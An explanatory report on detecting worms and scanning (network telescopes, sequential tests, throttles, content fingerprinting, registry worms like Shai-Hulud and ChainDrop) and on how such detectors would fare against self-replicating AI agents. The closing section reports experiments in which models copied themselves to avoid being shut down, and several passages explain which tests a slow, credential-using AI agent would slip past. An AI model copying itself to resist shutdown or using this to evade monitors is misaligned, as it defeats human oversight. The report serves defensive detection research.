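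The calculations so far use IPv4, the older address system. Its successor, IPv6, has 2^128 addresses instead of 2^32. A single IPv6 subnet normally contains 2^64 addresses, and a machine sending a million probes a second would take more than 580,000 years to try them all. Worms therefore cannot spread through IPv6 by random probing, so monitoring an empty block of addresses does not catch them. Anyone who scans IPv6 needs some information about where the machines are.

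Finally, the formula assumes that scanners treat the telescope's addresses like any others. The big telescopes have used the same blocks for many years, and researchers have published where they are. Degen and colleagues compared equal-sized blocks and found that the largest telescope received probes from at least 19.9 per cent fewer senders than two others, which suggests that some senders avoid it.

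### Telescopes in 2025 and 2026

The largest telescope open to researchers belongs to the University of California San Diego (UCSD), where a research group called CAIDA runs it. Telescopes have shrunk because the internet has almost run out of unused IPv4 addresses, which has made them valuable. Degen and colleagues report that over about ten years UCSD's telescope lost 34 per cent of its addresses and Merit's lost 96 per cent. They also used a smaller telescope, new and little-known, at SURF, the Dutch research network. Kempen and colleagues built theirs from 336 rented cloud machines. The last column of the table applies the detection formula to these sizes.

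| Telescope | Addresses | Share of IPv4 | Time to a 95% chance of one probe from a machine sending 10 random probes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | 10.9 million | 0.254% | 2 minutes |
| Merit | 476,000 | 0.011% | 45 minutes |
| SURF | 66,300 | 0.0015% | 5.4 hours |
| Cloud | 336 | 0.000008% | 44 days |

UCSD's telescope could therefore still record a randomly probing worm within minutes, if it was working. Merit's archive is missing 28,549 hourly files between October 2005 and June 2025, about a sixth of the total, and over half of the gaps date from 2011 to 2014. Ismail and colleagues list traffic surges among the possible causes, which is worrying because a fast worm would produce one. UCSD's telescope also sometimes drops packets because its hardware has not kept up with the growth in traffic, according to CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope*.

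Faulty settings can also look like changes in internet traffic. In *Monitoring and Understanding the Data Collected by the UCSD-NT*, Männel (2025) traced an apparent fall in traffic at UCSD to addresses that the operators had added to their filter list. *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope*, a 2025 study of the UCSD instrument, describes how the operators can now catch such errors by checking their own records against other people's internet-wide scans.

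No single telescope records all scanning. Kempen and colleagues ran their cloud telescope for about two and a half weeks in April 2025 and compared its data with data from UCSD's and SURF's telescopes. Together the three recorded 941,000 scanners, but only 0.6 per cent appeared in all three. About 766,000, or 81 per cent, appeared only at UCSD, 97,000 only at SURF and nearly 7,000 only in the cloud.

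Degen and colleagues found a much higher overlap. They took a block of 65,536 addresses from each of the UCSD, Merit and SURF telescopes, and 37 per cent of all senders reached all three blocks within an hour. The two results are compatible because Degen and colleagues compared blocks of equal size and counted anyone who sent a packet, whereas Kempen and colleagues compared telescopes of very different sizes and counted only senders that passed their test for scanning. A machine probing at random must send about 74 probes a second to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching all three blocks in an hour, so the 37 per cent probably consists largely of fast, indiscriminate scanners, which are the easiest for any telescope to catch. Neither study can measure what share of all scanning the telescopes miss, because a scanner that avoids every telescope is never counted.

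**Cloud telescopes** receive traffic from far more senders for their size. Each address in Kempen and colleagues' telescope received packets from an average of 46 senders an hour, compared with 0.09 at UCSD, and the experiment cost about $1,400. Scanners that appeared only at UCSD or SURF most often tried Telnet, an old remote-login service common on household devices, while those that appeared only in the cloud favoured encrypted websites, administration panels and mail servers. Some of the cloud-only scanners tried thousands of ports on a few machines. If an AI agent searched for servers with GPUs, many of which are in data centres, its probes would probably look more like those of the cloud-only scanners. A cloud telescope is therefore the better place to look for it, though 336 addresses would catch only a broad search.

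Sensor placement also matters. Kempen and colleagues found that two regions of the same cloud company shared more senders than two companies in the same city did, so a telescope at one company misses some senders. Earlier projects had this limitation, including DScope, which used cheap temporary machines at Amazon. Their addresses changed often, and some of the traffic may have been meant for the previous customer.

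**Reactive telescopes** reply to the sender so that it continues the exchange and reveals more about its purpose. *ChamaleoNet (2025)* describes a system that does this with the unused addresses in a working network. When a packet arrives for a machine or service that does not respond, a programmable switch forwards it to a collector, which can record it silently or reply in place of the missing machine. Attackers engage more with a mixture of live and unused addresses than with an empty block. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope (2026)* uses a reactive telescope to study attacks on a flaw in web-server software. Since Guan and colleagues' worm devises a separate attack for each machine, the contents of a connection could be more informative than the port number. But a reactive telescope can still observe only attackers that try its addresses.

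**IPv6 telescopes** have to attract scanners by making unused addresses look occupied. Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, did this with unused parts of an internet provider's address space. They announced routes to the addresses, registered domain names, obtained website security certificates and got some of the addresses onto the lists of active machines that scanners use. Traffic to these blocks rose about a thousandfold, and over ten months the telescope collected more than 600 million packets from 1,900 networks. More than 90 per cent of the scanning was simple checks for whether a machine was there.

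Scanning of IPv6 is growing fast. Tanveer and colleagues also had data from 230,000 servers at a large content-delivery company, where weekly scanning traffic rose from between 10 and 60 million packets in early 2022 to about a billion by the end of 2023. The detection formula can't be used on this traffic, because p has no meaning when scanners choose their targets from lists. CAIDA's annual report for 2025 (CAIDA, 2026) describes a new project to place more telescopes and honeypots for IPv4 and IPv6 addresses around the internet, including in public clouds.

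The decoys that Tanveer and colleagues planted might also be useful against AI agents. An agent searching for targets could consult the same public records of domain names and certificates, find a decoy listed there, and contact it as it would a real server. An agent that took its next target from files on a machine it had already hacked would have no reason to contact a decoy.

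## How networks recognise a scanning machine

On a network that people use, unlike on a network telescope, the operator can see whether each connection attempt succeeds. Ordinary programs mostly contact machines that exist, because they get the addresses from links, name lookups or settings files. A machine that doesn't have its targets' addresses has to guess them, and most guesses reach an empty address or a machine that doesn't run the targeted service. Its connection attempts therefore fail far more often than an ordinary machine's.

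Early detectors made little use of whether a machine's connections succeeded. Snort, a widely used open-source detector, flagged any machine that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds, even if every connection succeeded. A rule like this wrongly flags busy web crawlers and misses slow scanners.

### The threshold random walk

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, replaced the fixed count with a statistical test. Each time an outside machine tries a local address for the first time, the test records a success or a failure. It then compares two hypotheses: that the machine is benign, and that it is a scanner. Let θ₀ be the chance that a benign machine's attempt succeeds and θ₁ the lower chance that a scanner's does. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the outcomes so far if the machine is a scanner, divided by their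 probability if it is benign. It starts at 1. If the outcomes are independent, each one multiplies it by a fixed factor:

- a success multiplies Λ by θ₁/θ₀, which is less than 1
- a failure multiplies Λ by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀), which is more than 1

The test flags the machine as a scanner when Λ reaches an upper threshold, clears it when Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next attempt. The statistician Abraham Wald had worked out in the 1940s where to put the thresholds. If α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept and β is the share of scanners the test should catch, the upper threshold is β/α and the lower one is (1 − β)/(1 − α).

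The upper threshold, A, limits the false-alarm rate. Any sequence of outcomes that takes Λ to A is at least A times as probable for a scanner as for a benign machine. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of flagging a scanner is at least A times the probability of flagging a benign machine. The probability of flagging a scanner cannot exceed 1, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 1/A.

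Jung and colleagues set θ₀ to 0.8, θ₁ to 0.2, α to 1 per cent and β to 99 per cent. The upper threshold is then 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one 1/99. Each failure multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. Three failures in a row bring Λ to 64, still below the upper threshold, and a fourth brings it to 256, so the test flags the machine. Four successes in a row clear the machine. The method is called a threshold random walk because each outcome moves Λ up or down by an equal step on a logarithmic scale.

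Each successful connection moves the walk a step away from the threshold, so a scanner that succeeds one time in five usually needs more than four attempts to reach it. Wald's approximation gives an average of 5.4 attempts, or 6.6 after allowing for the fact that the walk moves in whole steps. If the scanner succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the uncorrected average rises to 11.8, because its behaviour is closer to a benign machine's. The test works best on a network where most addresses are empty.

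The test does not depend on how fast a machine scans. Four failures count the same whether they occur within a second or over a day, as long as the detector keeps a record of them.

### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 24 hours of connection logs from each of two research institutes in Berkeley, California. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had about 131,800 addresses, of which 4.4 per cent were in use. The International Computer Science Institute had 512, with 42 per cent in use. At the larger site, about 99.5 per cent of the machines already known to be hostile had failed to connect at every address they tried, partly because a firewall blocked most of the ports they targeted. Most of the other outside machines had failed either every time or never.

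Among machines that tried at least four addresses, the test caught 13,867 of 14,103 hostile or suspect ones at the larger site and 286 of 294 at the smaller one. It wrongly flagged none of the 96 benign machines at the smaller site and 33 of 2,811 at the larger one, or 1.2 per cent, slightly above the target. If each connection attempt by a benign machine had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the test would have flagged only about 11 of the 2,811. But real failures come in runs, and 29 of the 33 were web crawlers or proxies (machines that relay other people's web requests), which can try one broken link after another.

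The next table compares three detectors on the larger site's data, leaving out worms and traffic to ports the firewall blocked. Both sites were already running one of the three, Bro (now called Zeek). For common services, Bro counted only failed connections, and the sites had set it to flag a machine after 20 addresses.

| Detector | Scanners and suspects flagged, of 813 | Benign machines flagged | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
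|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 780 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 91 | 57 | 14.1 |

The comparison is biased towards the random walk. Nobody knew for certain which machines were scanners, so Jung and colleagues classed a machine as suspect if connections to more than 80 per cent of the addresses it tried had failed. The random walk detects that same property. They acknowledge that this reasoning is nearly circular, but argue that the suspects also resembled known scanners in other ways, such as how many inactive addresses they tried.

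The average of 4.1 is well below the predicted 5.4 or 6.6, so the scanners in the data must have failed almost every time, which made them easy cases. The test also reached no decision on most machines. About 54,900 at the larger site looked suspect from their failure rate, but only 692 of them had tried four addresses there.

### Blocking infected machines from inside

An outside scanner may send a network only one or two probes, but a sensor beside an infected machine can record nearly all the probes that machine sends. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) therefore applies the test to an organisation's own machines rather than outside ones. It divides the network into small cells, ideally one machine each, and puts a detector in the switch at the edge of each cell. A worm that controls a machine can disable its security software but can't easily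 disable the switch.

Switches have little memory and little time per packet, so the detector keeps one number for each machine: failures minus successes. With the success rates in the worked example, Λ depends only on that difference, so little is lost. The detector works as follows:

1. It adds 1 when a machine tries to open a connection.
2. It subtracts 2 if a reply arrives, which turns the presumed failure into a success.
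3. It takes 1 off any positive count every minute, so that occasional failures don't build up.
4. It stops the count from falling below −20, so that a long good record can't hide a later infection indefinitely.
5. If the count passes a threshold, it blocks new connections from the machine but lets existing ones continue.

Weaver and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10 for an organisation's own machines. They chose a cautious value because a false alarm cuts off somebody's computer. In the worked example, a difference of 10 would mean a likelihood ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

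Weaver and colleagues tested the method on 72 minutes of traffic between the same Berkeley laboratory's 6,000 machines and the internet. Three internal machines passed the threshold of 10, and all three were probably harmless. One seemed to be running a badly configured program that made name lookups, and the other two were using file-sharing services. The threshold for outside machines was 5, and more than 470 passed it. The researchers checked about 40 of these by hand and found one false alarm.

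Blocking stops an outbreak if each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before the switch blocks it. Suppose a worm can send 10 probes before it is blocked, half of them go to addresses inside the organisation, and a share v of those internal addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine then infects an average of 10 × 0.5 × v others, which is less than one if v is below 20 per cent. Few networks have such a high share of vulnerable machines. An organisation can also lower v cheaply by scattering its computers over a larger range of private addresses. If 65,536 computers were spread over 16.8 million addresses, they would occupy one address in 256.

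This calculation assumes the worm finds its victims by chance. An agent that already knows which addresses belong to vulnerable machines could infect several before the switch blocked it, and scattering the addresses would not slow it down. Its successful connections would also keep its count low.

A worm that makes one failed probe a minute can still spread, but slowly enough to give people time to respond. Weaver and colleagues consider a network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm that sends half its probes inside the network. The number of infected machines doubles about every 8.5 minutes at one probe a second, and about every 8.5 hours at one probe a minute.

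### Limiting new connections

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed a test based on how fast a machine tries to contact new machines, whether or not the attempts succeed. An infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an uninfected one makes connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes software that runs on each computer and limits how fast that computer can connect to new addresses. The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses the computer contacted and allows connections to them without delay. Requests to any other address join a queue, and the throttle releases one address a second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle stops all new connections. A legitimate program that briefly exceeds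 the limit is delayed only for a short time.

The throttle lets through one request to a new address each second and queues the rest. A worm that tries r new addresses a second therefore adds about r − 1 requests a second to the queue, and should reach the limit of 100 after 100/(r − 1) seconds. For a test worm making 20 attempts a second, that is 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4, and only five of the worm's connections got through. The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm from 2001, in 0.25 seconds and Slammer in 0.02 seconds. A program that contacts no more than one new address a second never builds up a queue, however many machines it attacks.

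The throttle protects other people's machines more than the one it runs on, so it needs wide adoption. On a test network of 16 computers without the throttle, Nimda reached all of them in about 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on half of the computers didn't slow it. With the throttle on three-quarters of them, Nimda reached about half the computers in the same time, and with the throttle on all of them, it didn't spread.

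False alarms depended on which machines the researchers looked at. Twycross and Williamson ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle, and it mistook no legitimate traffic for a worm. Weaver and colleagues tried the same method on the Berkeley laboratory's outgoing traffic and found three name servers with queues of 3,400 to 11,400 requests. Name servers normally contact many machines, so an operator would have to exempt them. Three ordinary web users would also have noticed delays of 15 seconds or more.

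Later designs combined the two approaches. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined sequential testing with a limit on connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applied a sequential test to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations. The 2008 test could catch a worm that rarely fails to connect, but only if the worm contacts new destinations quickly.

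### Fingerprinting what a worm sends

Two systems from 2004 examined the contents of traffic instead. Copies of a worm usually send the same code, and ordinary traffic seldom carries the same string of bytes from many senders to many recipients.

*Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes EarlyBird, a system that reduces 40-byte strings from passing packets to short numerical fingerprints and counts how often each one recurs. When a fingerprint has appeared three times, EarlyBird starts counting the different addresses that send and receive it. At 30 senders and 30 recipients, it reports a worm and writes a filtering rule that can block packets containing the string.

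Singh and colleagues ran EarlyBird for eight months on a part of the University of California San Diego's network with about 5,000 computers, and it detected every worm outbreak reported on public security mailing lists during that period. One of these worms, Kibvu.B, was barely active. In the 40 minutes after it first appeared, EarlyBird recorded 37 infection attempts on 30 machines, just enough to reach the threshold.

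Lower thresholds detect worms sooner but produce more false alarms. With a minimum of two senders and two recipients, EarlyBird found Slammer within one second instead of five, but it reported about a hundred times as many strings, most of them probably harmless. Even at the higher setting, standard phrases in web and email traffic caused false alarms, and Singh and colleagues had to exclude more than 2,000 of these phrases. Spam and popular BitTorrent downloads also looked like worms, because many machines were sending the same content to many others.

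*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) first picks out machines that have failed to connect to several addresses. It then searches only what those machines send when they do connect, looking for recurring blocks of content. This leaves much less traffic to search, but the system has to wait for scanners to reach it. Kim and Karp simulated a worm like Code Red with about 339,000 vulnerable machines. A typical monitor working alone took more than 9,000 seconds to collect five copies of the worm's code, by which time the worm had infected over a quarter of the machines. With 63 monitors, the fastest collected five copies in just under 4,000 seconds, before the worm had infected 1 per cent. When the monitors also shared the addresses of scanners they had seen, the time fell to about 1,500 seconds.

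Kim and Karp also tested a worm whose code changed on every attempt, apart from a standard web request and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the flaw. Autograph still found a usable fingerprint when they set it to look for short blocks, though short blocks are more likely to match harmless traffic. The method only works if a long enough sequence stays the same across attempts, and Guan and colleagues' worm could leave almost none. An intruder who logs in with a valid password may send no attack code to match.

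Encryption is an even broader obstacle because it hides most of the strings that EarlyBird and Autograph relied on. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2004 that widespread encryption would force a rethink of much of the security market. Encryption does not affect the tests that count failures or new connections.

### Movement between machines inside a network

An intruder that controls one machine in an organisation may spread to others there, which security teams call lateral movement. Only sensors on the internal switches and routers are guaranteed to record it.

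Flow records from those devices contain enough information for several of these tests. Jung and colleagues used flow records of this kind that also showed whether each connection succeeded. The throttle needs only addresses and times.

The records have to be complete, however. A failed attempt may consist of a single packet, which sampled records would nearly always miss.

There is also less evidence about false alarms inside a network than at its edge. Weaver and colleagues wanted to test their detector on internal traffic but couldn't obtain any. Some programs that caused their false alarms, such as Windows file sharing and printer monitoring, are mostly used within an organisation, so false alarms are probably more common there. Internal sensors can still detect a noisy worm. In May 2004, San Diego's outer router was dropping all incoming traffic to the port that the Sasser worm used,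 but EarlyBird identified the worm from internal traffic alone.

A quieter intruder's connections may not fail, so a detector needs to test whether they are unusual. Jung and colleagues describe an early design by Leckie and Kotagiri that learns how often outside machines contact each local address. It then compares a visitor's choices with that pattern and with a scanner's, which it assumes would be spread evenly across all addresses. A visitor that contacts rarely used machines looks more like a scanner, but so does a legitimate user connecting to their own seldom-used computer. Jung and colleagues had planned to learn such patterns themselves, but dropped the idea when they found that failure rates alone sharply separated scanners from legitimate visitors.

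That choice made sense for scanning worms. A history of which machines normally contact each other is more useful against an intruder whose connections succeed. A detector could list all pairs of internal machines that have communicated in recent months and report any new pair. It would not need packet contents or failed connections, but new pairs also arise when somebody changes jobs or installs a server. If each of 6,000 machines contacted one unfamiliar machine a week, the detector would raise about 860 alarms a day.

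### An agent that investigates each target

Air and colleagues' agents take 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. At that pace, a replica contacts one or two new targets an hour. Williamson's throttle allows 3,600 an hour, so the replica would not trigger it or any other test of connection speed.

The threshold random walk might detect an agent that works slowly, because the test ignores the time between connections. Whether it does depends on how the agent finds its targets. An agent that guesses addresses can learn within seconds that an address is empty, so it could collect four failures, enough to be flagged, long before it finds a machine worth an hour's work. An agent that starts with good addresses rarely fails. With the settings in the worked example, the test would flag about 50 per cent of machines that fail at half the addresses they try, but only 0.4 per cent of those that fail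 at a fifth.

"Failure" here means that no connection was made. If a server answers and the agent then spends an hour trying passwords and attacks that don't work, the random walk still records one success. It also doesn't count further attempts on the same address.

Weaver and colleagues' detector counts attempts on different ports of one machine separately, so it is more likely to respond to a long investigation. A computer has 65,535 possible ports for ordinary connections and usually offers services on only a few of them. An agent that quickly tried a few dozen ports to find out what the machine was running would probably exceed the threshold on its first target, while one that went straight to a known service would not.

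An organisation can also detect scanning by watching for contact with unused addresses on its internal network. Weaver and colleagues mention two companies, Forescout and Mirage Networks, whose products did this in 2004. Such products would respond to an agent that explored the network by guessing addresses, even if it did so slowly.

If a replica knows a server's address, connects on the first attempt and logs in with a valid password, only the test for unfamiliar pairs is likely to flag it. That test would also flag a technician logging in to that server for the first time.

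## Worms that spread without scanning

The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, found its next targets in files on the computers it had infected, including each computer's list of other machines' names. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that guessing addresses would not have worked, because so few addresses were in use. Many later worms also spread without guessing addresses. Worms like these are a closer comparison than Slammer or Code Red for an AI agent that chooses its targets.

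### Three ways to find targets without guessing

A worm's author can collect the addresses of likely victims before releasing it. Staniford and colleagues describe a worm whose first copy starts with 10,000 to 50,000 addresses and gives half of its remaining list to each machine it infects. They also considered a list of all 12.6 million web servers then on the internet, which would have taken up 48 megabytes. They calculated that if about three million of the servers were vulnerable and each copy infected ten more, the worm would need seven generations and could finish in under thirty seconds. A network telescope would receive none of its traffic, because the worm would contact only the servers on its list. By 2003, Weaver and colleagues had seen no worm that used a prepared list, though the first seconds of the Witty worm's spread in 2004 fit that description.

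A worm can also find targets in a list that someone else maintains. Online games, for example, keep directories of active servers, and a worm could query one of these directories. The company that runs the directory would then receive the worm's queries.

A worm can search an infected machine for records of other machines, as the Morris worm did. Its speed then depends on how many steps separate machines in this web of contacts. Each copy needs to reach only a few machines, and the infected computer has probably communicated with them before, so even an alarm that triggers when two machines connect for the first time might miss the worm. In their taxonomy, Weaver and colleagues conclude that such a worm may look normal at every site and abnormal only across the whole network, so detecting it may take sensors in a great many places.

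Staniford and colleagues call the third type a contagion worm. It spreads through the connections that users ordinarily make. An infected web server attacks the browsers that visit it, and each infected browser attacks the servers its user visits next. To estimate how far such a worm could spread, they examined a month of file-sharing traffic at a large university in November 2001. About 5,800 computers there had exchanged data with nine million outside addresses. If all those machines had shared one flaw, a worm that began on the university's computers could have reached most of the nine million within a month without making any unusual connections.

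The only sign in the flow records would have been some extra bytes in each connection. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes long, which is tiny compared with a music file. An agent that carried 119 gigabytes of model weights would be far easier to notice.

### Mydoom

Mydoom arrived as an email attachment on 26 January 2004. When somebody opened the attachment, the worm searched the computer's files for email addresses and sent itself to them. It looked up the mail server for each address, so it contacted real servers and sent practically nothing to unused IP addresses. Mydoom also left a back door on each infected computer, and about two weeks later telescopes detected other worms scanning for it.

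Companies that filtered email noticed Mydoom on the first day because so many copies were passing through their servers. MessageLabs, one of these companies, reported that one email in twelve carried the worm at the peak.

Administrators could also identify the infected machines from name-lookup logs, without reading any messages. An office computer normally sends its outgoing mail through its organisation's mail server, which looks up the recipients' servers. Mydoom sent its mail directly, so an infected computer suddenly started looking up the mail servers of many other organisations.

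A variant released in July 2004 searched for more addresses through Google and other search engines, and its queries made Google unavailable to some users for several hours. The taxonomy had suggested a year earlier that a worm might use Google to find targets. The search companies could observe the worm's queries directly, but these were still invisible to a telescope.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread on USB sticks and across local networks. It often moved between machines with no internet connection, so neither a network telescope nor an internet provider could have detected its spread.

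The best-known version of Stuxnet began infecting computers in June 2009. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it a year later while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Symantec later identified an earlier version that had been circulating since at least November 2007.

Stuxnet did produce some internet traffic, because infected computers that were online reported to two web addresses that looked like football sites. After the worm was found on a computer, Symantec monitored the traffic to those addresses and counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Internet providers could have logged the same lookups for a year before then, but nobody had a reason to suspect the names, so the traffic did not lead to the worm's discovery.

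### Shai-Hulud

npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages, ready-made pieces of JavaScript code. Developers who publish packages there often keep an access token, a kind of password for programs, on their computers. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread by stealing these tokens.

When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for an npm token. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that if the worm found one, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those versions exposed their own tokens. The worm didn't need to exploit a software flaw or contact an unknown address. Much of its traffic went to npm and to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and developers' computers contact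 both all day.

ReversingLabs, a security company, detected the worm on 15 September. It believes the first infected package was a version of rxnt-authentication. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* dates that version to 17:58:50 UTC on 14 September, so the worm went unnoticed for between 6 and 30 hours. Kaspersky names a different first package, ngx-bootstrap. The disagreement may matter little for the spread, because the first infected package did not necessarily infect the most people. Notes to an infographic, *Shai-Hulud* (2025), trace most of the 36 confirmed repositories of stolen data to ngx-bootstrap and another popular package, tinycolor.

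By 16 September researchers had found 187 infected packages. Their work was easier because the worm published stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories named "Shai-Hulud". It also sent stolen data to a web service whose free plan allowed 100 requests, and the service soon cut it off. Organisations that relied on official warnings could have learned of the worm much later. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), for example, is dated 29 September.

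A second version appeared in November and affected about 796 packages, according to Goldberg Security, roughly four times as many as the first. Checkmarx's *NPM Hit By Shai-Hulud, The Self-Replicating Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reported it on 24 November, the date *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives for the first sighting of its files. The matching dates don't show that researchers caught it within a day, because the files may have been published well before they were first seen.

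### Registry worms in 2026

By October 2026, there had been enough of these outbreaks for Trent (2026) to describe the pattern as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. Not every attempt spread widely. Snyk analysed four infected packages from the software company SAP that contained working code for spreading, and had seen no others when it published its analysis.

On 11 May, an attacker published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of programming tools, in six minutes. An outside researcher at the security company StepSecurity reported them within 20 minutes, according to TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026). TanStack's internal alerts had not caught the attack. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) adds that, as with Stuxnet, a malfunction helped expose the attack,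 which might have lasted far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some of the project's tests. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the wider outbreak reached roughly 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python.

The best-timed case is ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud that broke out on 4 August. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, and Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reconstructed the outbreak from the public records of npm and GitHub. All times are UTC:

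- **09:02** The attacker, using a maintainer's hijacked GitHub account, adds the worm to the source code of keyv, a package with over 150 million downloads a week.
- **09:08** A comment from the same account warns of suspicious changes and advises against publishing.
- **09:35** The project's automatic release system publishes the infected keyv.
- **09:38** The worm appears in a package belonging to somebody else.
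- **10:17** Somebody raises the first public alarm, about 43 minutes after the infected keyv came out.
- **10:39** npm begins removing infected versions.
- **13:20** The count reaches 444 packages.

Automatic monitors raised alerts before the public alarm. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports an alert from the company's npm monitor at about 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time (09:39 UTC), four minutes after the infected keyv release came out. StepSecurity's monitor started flagging releases at about the same time.

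The worm had infected two packages when those monitors responded and about a dozen by the time of the public alarm. Between the alarm and 13:20 the count grew about 37-fold, doubling every 35 minutes. More than 400 of the 444 packages were infected after the alarm, so the worm spread faster than people responded even though it was detected early.

But the package count exaggerates the number of separate break-ins, because the worm can use a single stolen identity to change many packages at once. Of the 444 packages, 141 belonged to one company. The worm reached a little over a dozen organisations, so by that measure it doubled about once an hour. Neither count includes the developers' computers and build servers that ran the worm, which would be the replicas in the sense used here.

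ChainDrop also interfered with the clean-up. Responders usually start by cancelling the stolen tokens after such a theft. But the worm left a program on infected machines that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and ran a command chosen by the attacker once it didn't. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, therefore advised responders to disconnect the machine from the network and clean it before cancelling any tokens.

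Requiring a person to approve every npm release through a phishing-resistant login step might have prevented most of the spread. Nicholas Weaver, the taxonomy's first author, told Krebs on Security in 2025 that npm should adopt this rule. Eleven months later, keyv's automatic system published the first infected version without such approval, and the worm then spread through npm tokens that could skip the second login step.

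### Who was in a position to notice

| Worm | What carried it | Who noticed | What they examined | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mydoom (2004) | email | mail-filtering companies | messages | same day |
| Stuxnet (2009 version) | USB sticks, local networks | an antivirus company | a faulty computer | about a year |
| Shai-Hulud (September 2025) | npm packages | security companies | published packages | 6 to 30 hours |
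| TanStack outbreak (May 2026) | npm packages | an outside researcher | published packages | within 20 minutes |
| ChainDrop (August 2026) | npm packages | automatic monitors | new releases | about 4 minutes |

Anyone with a block of unused addresses could have detected Slammer. For the worms in the table, the useful evidence was in the channels they spread through, and only people with access to those channels could find it. Mail companies could inspect mail, but nobody could monitor the USB sticks passing between Iranian contractors, and Stuxnet went undetected for a year.

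Outside companies reported the TanStack and ChainDrop outbreaks on npm, although npm's owner has the fullest records of what happens there. They could do so because anyone can download and examine a new npm release. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a similar case from September 2026, when Aikido found an already documented worm in four releases that npm's own malware scanning had let through.

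Monitoring a registry also avoids the problem that encryption poses for network sensors, because anyone can read the packages there even though they are delivered over encrypted connections. ChainDrop put an identical main file into every package it infected, so content matching like EarlyBird's would work well on npm today against any worm whose code stays the same.

### How much the discoveries depended on noise

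These worms may have been caught quickly because they were noisy, and a more restrained agent might not be. Mydoom flooded the world's mail servers. The first Shai-Hulud put its name on public repositories, and ChainDrop published more than 2,200 infected versions in under four hours. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a much quieter operation on the same registry. Its attackers had published only eight malicious packages since August 2023, and news reports still described it as an active threat three years later.

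ChainDrop's first alert does not fit this objection, because it came when only two infected packages had been published and the monitors had very little volume to go on. The evidence was in the release itself, where the attacker had left keyv's working code unchanged but added two files and an instruction to run one of them during installation. A slower worm would have had to make a similar change to its first package.

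The monitors had two advantages, though. The keyv package is one of the most heavily used on npm and may get closer attention than an obscure one. Security companies had also been studying this family of worms for almost a year. The first Shai-Hulud was new to them, and it ran for at least six hours. They would probably take longer to notice an agent that spread through a new channel than one that spread through a registry in 2026, because they already have experience with registry worms.

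A registry worm also cannot grow without leaving public traces. Each newly stolen account is useful to it only if it publishes a release from that account, and all releases are public. Spreading more slowly reduces the number of releases per day but not the number per victim, so monitors get another chance to detect the worm with each new victim.

Remote logins between servers leave records too, but they are private. If an agent used stolen passwords to move through a thousand organisations, each might have one or two unusual logins in its own logs. No outside company routinely collects all of those logs the way StepSecurity and Elastic collect npm releases, so perhaps nobody could recognise the logins as one outbreak.

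## How AI agents have copied themselves in experiments

In early experiments on AI self-replication, agents did not have to break into a machine before copying themselves to it. Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 of them copied themselves in response to prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). As Air and colleagues point out, Pan's agents already had access to the machine they were copying to. With that access, one downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70 per cent of the time. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test suite, did include obtaining access and resources, but it scored each step separately. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families, and in 15 of those families Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least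 once in ten tries. Black and colleagues, who tested five models, still concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

Scoring each step separately can make replication look easier than it is, because failing any step ends the attempt. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90 per cent of the time completes all eight only 43 per cent of the time.

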